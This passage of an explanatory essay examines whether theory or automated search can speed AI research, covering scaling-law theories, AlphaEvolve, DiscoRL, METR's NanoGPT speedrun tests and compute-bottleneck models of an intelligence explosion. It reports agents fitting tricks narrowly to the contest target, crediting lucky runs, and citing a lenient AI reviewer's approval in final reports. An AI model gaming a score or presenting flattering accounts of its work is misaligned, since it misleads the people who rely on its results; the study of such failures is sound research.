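Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponent hardly depends on the text. They trace it to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Once a model makes confident predictions, softmax shrinks the slopes in a way that makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/D^(1/3) for a wide range of data. They argue that another part of the loss halves when the network is twice as wide and twice as deep. Such a network has about eight times as many parameters, so the exponent for parameters is also one third. Equal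 exponents imply that text and parameters should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment.

Simon and colleagues had written two months earlier that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions. The measurements are too imprecise to show whether they are. For example, a later analysis of Hoffmann's experiments put the exponent for text at 0.37 instead of 0.28, and Liu and Gore count both as close to one third.

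They suggest that Cagnetta's exponents apply early in training, before predictions become confident, and that an exponent of one third applies later. If so, a developer who extrapolated from Cagnetta's small models would badly underestimate the value of more text. Like Kaplan's rule, the formula would have passed every test at small scale and then failed at large scale, even though it was derived from theory.

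Even with fixed exponents, the multipliers in front of each term, such as the 410.7 in Hoffmann's formula, would still be unknown. Liu and Gore expect them to depend on the data, the architecture and the optimizer, and want researchers to measure them. With an exponent of one third, a change that lowers the multiplier for text by 20 per cent is worth as much as doubling the amount of text. Liu and Gore think Muon is a change of this sort. A developer could use their theory to predict the general shape of the curve, but would have to find out by experiment how far a new method lowers it.

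### Which experiments a theory could replace

Hyperparameter sweeps are the best candidates for replacement by theory, because μP has already replaced some of them. Simon and colleagues ask whether theory could eventually eliminate every hyperparameter, and even partial success would make many training runs unnecessary.

A theory could also reduce the number of scaling runs. A curve that relates loss to the amount of text has three unknowns: the unavoidable loss, the multiplier and the exponent. If theory supplies the exponent, developers need fewer runs to estimate the other two, and extrapolating to large models becomes more reliable. They would still want to check that a new architecture has the same exponent as the old one.

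Theory might help with some choices of data, but a favourable exponent is not enough to justify a choice. The exponent describes how quickly a model learns to predict more text of the same kind, and a developer also wants to know what else the model will be able to do. For example, the loss falls faster on TinyStories than on Wikipedia, but simple stories are not better preparation for answering questions about chemistry.

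Individual capabilities are much harder to predict. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability from how often the relevant skill would help to predict the training text. But this requires first identifying the skill and estimating its frequency, and their method for doing so took too much computation to use on any but their smallest model. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes, so a typical prediction probably depends on many skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that all knowledge comes in separate pieces.

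Theory is little help in predicting transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* gives the example of writing Ruby code, writing Python code and designing a jet turbine. The two programming tasks are obviously the most alike, but there is no clear way to derive this from the mathematical form of the three objectives. Developers choosing training tasks for a language model face thousands of less obvious cases.

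Many existing architectures behave alike, which makes them easier to theorize about, but a theory of what they have in common doesn't identify a better one. It may still show inventors where to look. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that their formula underestimates how fast convolutional networks, an older design mostly used for images, learn on some artificial data. These networks learn faster because they automatically treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The researchers raise the possibility of an undiscovered design with a larger exponent for language. Finding one would matter far more than finding another optimizer like Muon, and the theory at least identifies the exponent as the number to raise.

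A theory of this kind could plausibly replace a large share of routine runs, but it would be much less useful for the experiments used to choose between new ideas.

### Is the data too complicated?

Some sceptics think this division is permanent. Michaud and colleagues observe that a model has to know a lot of physics to predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists. A complete theory of the skills that text requires would have to cover everything people write about, and no short set of equations could do that.

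The commenter who brought up the jet turbine compares models to materials. Nearly all gases obey the same simple laws, whatever their molecules are like, but the force that breaks a piece of metal can depend on the flaws in that particular piece. The average loss over billions of tokens may be like the pressure of a gas, while the ability to write good Ruby may be like the metal's breaking point. The commenter thinks theorists should study data more, because today's sophisticated theory has only a weak connection to leading models. *Quick Paper Review* asks in reply why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist, in the data or anywhere else.

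The success of Cagnetta's formula is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, because it used just two numbers summarizing a large body of text to predict how quickly small models would learn that text. But the formula predicts loss, which can be a poor guide to abilities, as Zhao's tests of transformer modifications showed. Even if theory can predict loss, the sceptics could still be right that it can't predict nearly everything else that makes one model more useful than another.

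### Could AI systems produce the theory?

AI systems have recently become much better at research mathematics. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models attempt ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI tried all ten, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

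In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solve or make substantial progress on long-standing problems. They range from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. The estimate covers only these ten problems, so it doesn't show how often the model failed on others.

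Simon and colleagues wrote their reply about AI before the May and August results, and might now expect more help from AI systems. But their prediction that people and AI would work together fits how OpenAI produced the ten results, since people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The mathematician Terence Tao also expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

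In all these cases, people had already stated the problem precisely, which no one has done for a theory of deep learning. Cagnetta's formula and Liu and Gore's one third each follow from their assumptions by fairly short calculations, which an AI system could probably do today. The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about real training, such as whether the main obstacle is unseen connections between distant tokens or shrinking slopes, and a proof can't establish which assumptions are correct. Ioffe and Szegedy likewise reasoned sensibly about batch normalization but started from the wrong cause.

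AI systems could also propose and test assumptions. A theory of scaling is easy to test because researchers can compare its predictions with new training runs. If proofs come to require very little time and compute, an AI system could work out the consequences of thousands of possible assumptions and use existing results to discard most of them.

The remaining theories would be hard to tell apart with small experiments. Ten times as much text would leave 52 per cent of the loss due to limited text if the exponent is 0.28, and 46 per cent if it is one third. Noise or a poorly chosen learning rate could easily hide that difference. With 1,000 times as much text, the figures would be 14 and 10 per cent, which are easier to distinguish, but the test would take at least 1,000 times as much compute.

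## Can automated search find better methods without theory?

Where theory can't predict which method will work, a program can still generate many candidates, measure each one and keep the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improved the software around language models this way. Other programs have searched for better ways to train models, or to run the training faster.

### The loop and its cost

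Nearly all of these searches repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose a variant of something that already works.
2. Run it.
3. Let an automatic test, the scorer, give it a number.
4. Keep the best variants and use them as starting points for new ones.

The compute a search needs is the number of trials times the compute per trial. If each trial trains a small model for a minute and a half on eight chips, ten thousand trials take 2,000 chip-hours, which a small company can afford. DeepSeek reported that one full training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Ten thousand trials of that size would occupy a million chips for more than three years. A search therefore needs tests that use little compute, proposals good enough that few trials are needed, or both.

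Two systems from Google DeepMind show how much good proposals help. FunSearch, from 2023, used small language models to propose programs. It needed millions of proposals, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses much stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of proposals are enough, so the search can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 333,000 hours, and 3,000 tests of 100 hours take 300,000. With a similar total amount of computing, AlphaEvolve can therefore handle problems whose tests take 300 times as long.

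AlphaEvolve doesn't need a theory of the problem, but its language models were trained on much of what people have published about programming and mathematics, including theory. Knowledge from that earlier research narrows the search even when nobody derives the answer from it, so "without theory" is a bit too strong.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to search for learning methods with almost no prior knowledge. Their system, AutoML-Zero, began with empty programs and changed them at random by adding, removing or altering basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The system scored each program on how accurately it told two kinds of tiny picture apart. The tests were so small that a single processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

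The search produced small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, then added refinements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time. The best program labelled about 84 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a simple network of the usual design. The search found a remarkable amount through random edits, but most of it was already known, and the problems were far smaller than the ones developers care about.

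Three years later, Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also at Google, searched for a better optimizer and gave the search a good starting point, AdamW. Each test took less than 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The result was Lion. Leaving out weight decay, it updates each weight like this:

1. Mix 90 per cent of the running average of past slopes with 10 per cent of the current slope.
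2. Look only at the sign of the mixture. If it is positive, lower the weight by the learning rate, and if it is negative, raise it by the same amount.
3. Update the running average, using 99 per cent of the old average and 1 per cent of the current slope.

If the average is 0.02 and the current slope is −0.1, the mixture is 0.018 − 0.010, or 0.008. That is positive, so the weight goes down by the full learning rate, as it would if the mixture were 8.

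Chen and colleagues reported that Lion trained some image models with up to five times less compute. The gains on language models were smaller. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, Lion was slower than Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers.

The loop produced Lion with some human help. Some programs kept improving on the small tests while getting worse on larger ones, so the researchers retested the most promising candidates on tasks about 10 and then 100 times as large. They also deleted the useless lines from the winning program by hand.

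Theory could have led to a rule quite similar to the one the search found. The calculation behind Muon limits how much the layer's output moves. If it instead limits the largest change to any single weight, the best update is the sign of each slope. Researchers had already tried taking the sign of an average of past slopes in 2018. The search contributed the particular way of mixing old and new slopes, and evidence that such a simple rule could compete with AdamW.

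### AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the code that scores each new version. The system prompts Google's Gemini models with several earlier programs and their scores, and the models propose an edit. It runs the new program on easy tests first and drops it if it does badly, so few bad programs reach the tests that need more compute. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps a varied archive of programs to build on.

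Novikov and colleagues applied it to several parts of Google's own computing:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How a program divides up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23% faster |
| Low-level code for a transformer's attention | Running time, with checks on the output | 32% faster |
| How data centres assign jobs to machines | Simulation of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |

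The first of these shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A chip can't multiply two large tables of numbers all at once, so the program splits them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on details of the chip, and AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing it. The researchers collected the table shapes that came up in real use, ran the search on half of them and measured the gain on the rest, which guards against a rule that suits only the shapes it was tuned on.

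A 23 per cent gain in speed cuts the running time of this multiplication by about 19 per cent. If that saved only 1 per cent of training time, the multiplication took up roughly 5 per cent of it. Even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only that 5 per cent, so this kind of search has to move on to other parts of the system to keep producing gains.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers a lot of time. The white paper compares days of automated experiments with several months of dedicated work, while Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) gives the expert effort as weeks.

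The scorers in these cases are unusually good. Changing the tile size can't alter the result of the multiplication, so running time is nearly all that matters. But the gains are limited to speed. The model does the same calculations as before and learns exactly as much from each one. A method that made it learn more from the same number of calculations would be harder to score, because each test would involve training a model.

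A computer can also check AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result exactly. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method before it, from 1969, needed 49.

Writing the scorer can take most of the effort. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user normally has to provide it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding constraints and rewards to steer it towards valid solutions. Tasks that need experiments by hand are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

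### DiscoRL

An ordinary search learns one number from each trial. DiscoRL, another DeepMind system, gets more out of its trials by calculating how the score would change if the method changed slightly. The method in question is an updating rule for reinforcement learning, which researchers have usually designed themselves. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoRL*, replaced it with a neural network, the meta-network, and trained that network as follows:

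1. Many agents play different games at the same time. They all learn with the same meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines the loss that the agent's training tries to reduce.
2. At first the meta-network's parameters are random, so the agents learn nothing useful.
3. A program measures how well the agents do after some training. It works backwards through their learning to find how each parameter of the meta-network affected the result.
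4. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have helped the agents learn better, and the process repeats.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search that used 57 Atari games. *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a much smaller search of the same kind, reports that the Disco57 search used about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in all. A person making 15 moves a second without a break would need 72 years to take that many steps.

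The best test of whether a discovered rule generalises is its performance on games outside the search. The search that produced Disco57 did not include ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, yet the paper in *Nature* reports that Disco57 did better there than the established rules. Oh and colleagues also found that the rule worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search. They then added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the search, which produced a stronger rule, Disco103. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and a survival game called Crafter. Only Crafter was new to Disco103, so the Atari and ProcGen scores show how well the search worked but not how far the rule generalises.

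This is probably the best evidence that search can find a general learning method, and not just faster code. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper in the same line of work, had already reported a rule found on toy problems that was competitive on a much harder benchmark. But all of these tests used games or simulated worlds, where scores are very easy to obtain. It is still unknown how such a rule would perform when an agent has to cooperate with a teammate who is also learning. The results also don't show that a similar search could find a better way to train large language models, where every trial would take far more computation.

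People also learn less from DiscoRL's rule than they would from an equation. Oh and colleagues found that some of the agents' new predictions anticipated large rewards, but nobody can read the rule and see why it works. The search therefore improved a method without adding much to the theory of reinforcement learning.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL follow a fixed procedure, but an agent built on a language model can decide what to try next, as a researcher does. Researchers can compare such agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest for which Keller Jordan developed Muon. Contestants use eight chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on new text as fast as possible.

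METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from an AI system, METR sorted the records by how original the idea was. Fairly routine changes, such as tuning a setting or switching to a new software library, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5. That figure understates the deeper ideas' value to the field, because they include Muon, which large companies went on to use.

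Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent made a calculation use memory more efficiently. Another found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four to be deep, but recent human records are mostly no deeper, and four cases are too few to show a difference between agents and people. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these records or how closely people directed the agents.

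In July, METR ran its own agents to measure what they could achieve on a known budget. It first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 per cent faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or about $2,500 of labour at $150 an hour.

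METR then measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Each of six models started from a recent record of about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. It took about that much to achieve a gain of 1.3 per cent, as a person would. With $10,000, a person would gain about 4 per cent at METR's rate, but Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

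The horizons depend heavily on the estimate for people, which is shaky:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is likely above $2,500, because METR did not include about 500 more hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about the contest over the year.

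Agents and people spent their resources very differently. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes part of this to its own set-up, which gave the agents 32 chips the whole time, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final speed-up much. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. One of the two contributors thought that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each of them spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

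The company Prime Intellect reports a much larger search in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes, making about 10,000 runs and using 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, which beat the human record of 2,990 by 2 per cent, a small improvement for that much computing.

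Newer models search better. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days, which is 82 per cent of the way to a human record of 2,600. Opus 4.8 got 39 per cent of the way. These are the company's own figures, and it is hard to know how much of the gain came from ideas the models had picked up from published work. METR had to discard some early runs for this reason. Those runs started from an old record, and one agent's stated plan was to apply "known speedrun improvements".

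The size of the gain also depends heavily on how well optimised the code is at the start. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small language model and asks for a faster version. In June 2026, the company's *When AI builds itself* reported that the average speed-up had risen from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in roughly a year. METR's 1.5 per cent is far smaller, but dozens of people had already spent almost two years removing inefficiencies from the speedrun, whereas Anthropic's code still has plenty for the model to find. Anthropic's test shows that agents have become very good at applying what programmers know, but the speedrun is closer to the situation of a developer whose training code is already well optimised.

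### When the score and the goal come apart

These searches work best when the test takes little compute and measures almost exactly what the developer wants. Running time is close to an ideal measure, and the score in a game is nearly as good. A search has no theory to correct for errors in the test, so its results can be no better than the test.

Luck is one source of error. Suppose that measured training times vary by 0.5 per cent from run to run, and that an agent tries 650 variants that are all equally fast. The luckiest will appear to be about 1.5 per cent faster. Averaging eight runs of each variant reduces this apparent gain to about 0.5 per cent but requires eight times as many runs. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution claimed as progress, and so found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had only been selecting lucky runs.

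Other gains save time in the contest but would not help train another model, because they are fitted too closely to one target. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 made training stop at the first check where the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two agents' changes and would have rejected both of these tricks. He estimated that the changes worth keeping made up about 60 per cent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of that from GPT-5.5. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than what people contribute.

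Scale is a more serious problem, because a developer can't solve it by writing a stricter test. Suppose one change makes a small model train 3 per cent faster but does nothing for a large one, while another makes the small model train slightly slower but doubles the efficiency of the large one. A search on small models would keep the first change and discard the second. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* takes its title from gains that depend on scale, and a search that only trains a model of 124 million parameters is unlikely to find them.

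Small searches can still produce methods that work at large scale. Muon came out of the speedrun and DiscoRL's rules worked for larger agents, though Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew. Developers can also retest the best candidates at larger sizes, as the Lion team did. This helps remove changes that stop working at scale, but it can't recover changes that failed the small test and would have worked in larger models. Finding those would require testing many unpromising candidates at large scale, which would use up the compute that a small search saves. A theory that predicted which gains grow with scale would therefore be very valuable, even if it never led to a new method.

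### Research questions without a scorer

Open-ended research has no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, asked an agent to answer it, and had researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission.

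They did this for two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the longest horizon in METR's test. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, chips for experiments and internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This didn't happen, apart from one bug in the software around the model. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

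The agents and the human researchers started with similar ideas, but the agents tested theirs on small or artificial data sets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer considered a huge leap. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. More experiments would probably not have fixed the papers, because the agents had plenty of computing power and used it on the wrong questions.

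Kirgis and colleagues consider whether an AI reviewer could serve as the missing scorer. Their agents could send drafts to another copy of the model, instructed to referee them. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults human reviewers later found. But it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether such a reviewer would recognise a good one. A different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A search guided by a scorer like that could easily learn to write papers that score well without being good.

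Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues have not yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 on the speedrun. They also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a metric someone has already chosen.

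## How much does the need for experiments slow self-improvement?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had more computing power than they could use well, and one of the best speedrun contributors thought ideas were scarcer than chips. Chips could quickly become the scarcer of the two if AI systems became good researchers. A company could copy them to add the equivalent of millions of staff, but until it got more chips, it would have to run all their experiments on the ones it had. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of imbalance, and people on both sides of the argument about experiments use it.

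### Research output from thinking and testing

The formula is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It relates the pace of research, Y, to experiment compute, K, and cognitive labour, L:

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The halves give both inputs equal weight. Y, K and L all equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress at three times today's pace. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other.

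The formula is easiest to understand when ρ is −1, because it then adds thinking time to experiment time. Suppose each improvement takes 30 days, of which researchers spend 15 thinking and 15 waiting for experiments. With ten times the cognitive labour, the thinking takes 1.5 days and the improvement takes 16.5 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the thinking takes no time but the experiments still take 15 days, so without more compute, research can never go more than twice as fast as it does today.

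If ρ is closer to zero, extra thinking can replace some of the testing, perhaps because researchers plan their experiments better. Take ρ = −0.2, keep K at 1 and raise L to 10:

1. 10^(−0.2) is 0.63.
2. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815.
3. Raising 0.815 to the power of 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8.

The same calculation gives these speeds for other amounts of labour, always with today's experiment compute:

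| Cognitive labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

When ρ is below zero, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so the pace has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. With ρ = −0.2, for example, doubling the number of chips raises it from 32 to 64. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √K × √L, which has no ceiling, although a hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace only tenfold.

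The speeds in the table range from 1.8 to 3.2 with ten times the labour, but from 2 to 1,000 with a million times the labour. A company could therefore double or triple the pace of its research and still have little idea how close it was to a ceiling.

Even a fairly low limit on the speedup would allow dramatic progress. At 32 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 11 days. Researchers probably couldn't keep this up, because ideas get harder to find. Each improvement would take more experiments than the last, so a company that couldn't add chips would slow down again.

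### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best attempt to measure the relationship in AI research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their money between people and research compute from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on prices. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will buy more compute for each employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how much more. Compute per employee rises by about 5 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 21 per cent if it is 2. The elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so there is a ceiling only if it is below 1.

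Whitfill and Wu did the calculation in two ways, and got opposite answers.

In the first version, the input is raw compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That suggests compute can easily substitute for people, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. If that were right, and both inputs had equal weight, 1,000 times the cognitive labour would speed up research about 330 times on the same chips.

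In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu calculated this as research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for learning from smaller tests. A company with a third as much research compute as training compute has enough for a third of a full-sized run. If it can learn as much from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run about 333 of them. Because the largest models grew so much, the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could do little without them.

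The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

This difference matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves like this:

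growth of A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ represents whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. Once AI systems can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, so L rises in proportion to A. If labour can easily replace compute, Y eventually rises in proportion to A too, and the growth of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ). If Y has a ceiling, the growth of A is eventually proportional to only A^φ.

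Growth explodes when the exponent is greater than 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, the exponent is 1.2 if labour can replace compute, and growth keeps accelerating. If labour can't replace compute, the exponent is 0.5 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. An explosion in that case would require φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then cause an explosion without any AI researchers.

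Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a problem for the first version and a bigger one for the second, where the ratio is supposed to vary. They also calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain it, so the second version would be expected to fit the data closely. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some wages are estimates based on sources such as job advertisements.

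The first version has better data than the second. But if it described research correctly, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so moved the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. More observations of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the versions differ on whether developers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones.

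### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used evidence from the rest of the economy. In a passage that Davidson quotes, it cited a 2014 study in which Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that if the same value applied to AI research, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also conceded that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

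Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch had arrived at this figure, but the CES formula gives a similar result. With ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour speeds up research less than sixfold, and diminishing returns then slow it down. Other estimates of ρ he had heard ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

He gives many reasons not to apply these numbers to AI. In factory studies, the amount of labour per machine typically varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase cognitive labour by many factors of ten. No one has tested the formula over anything like that range. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch's ceiling, but the true ceiling could be lower or higher.

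The bottleneck should weaken when there is time to adapt. If a factory doubles its workforce tomorrow, most of the new workers will have no machines to use. Over several years, its managers can find ways to use them, and studies covering longer periods tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That assumes AI research can be organised to need much less compute, and manufacturing data can't show whether this is possible.

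The factory figures also describe increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. These are only guesses, but they suggest that having better researchers may speed up progress more than having more of them.

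Davidson then uses the formula to challenge the sceptics. Someone who accepts a ρ of −0.4 must believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's AI research by a factor of less than six. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and is doubtful about one below 30, because so many researchers could optimise every piece of software, design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. Most of these savings have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The argument has some appeal, but it relies on his intuition and that of researchers he talked to, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low maximum.

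Davidson seems to give most weight to the objection that the formula assumes a single route to better AI. There may be several, including better scaffolds, data and training methods, and AI researchers could concentrate on whichever needs the least compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improved agents without training a model, but neither experiment ran long enough to show whether such gains would continue with the same underlying model.

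His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the need for experiments would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones. He defined a full software explosion as one in which better algorithms alone do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He put the chance of this at 10 to 40 per cent, even allowing for limits on compute.

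### Cheaper experiments and larger models

Davidson also replies that the real input to research is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so as research succeeds, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

In the formula with ρ = −0.2, 1,000 times the labour gives a pace of about 10 if the number of experiments stays the same. If the number of experiments also rises tenfold, the pace is about 60 and the ceiling rises from 32 to 320.

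A sceptic can answer that developers need experiments close to the size of their largest models, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. Suppose a company has 10²⁶ FLOP a month for experiments, and its largest model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A test with 1 per cent of that compute takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company can run ten a month. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could run 20 of its old tests a month. But its largest model, still trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, now reaches the level that would once have taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A test at 1 per cent of the new model's scale still takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu rely on this reasoning in their second version.

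So the value of cheaper experiments depends on whether developers can learn from testing models that are an ever smaller fraction of the size of their best one. μP shows that they sometimes can, at least for hyperparameters. Kaplan's rule and Muon's shrinking advantage show that results from small models can also mislead.

Davidson argues from history that a shortage of near-frontier experiments doesn't usually limit algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he believes it didn't.

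This is strong evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is worthless without extra near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against milder versions of that view, because far more people worked on AI at the end of the decade than at the beginning, and their efforts may have compensated for the lack of large experiments. Some of the measured progress also came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't rely on such gains.

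### How long each round takes

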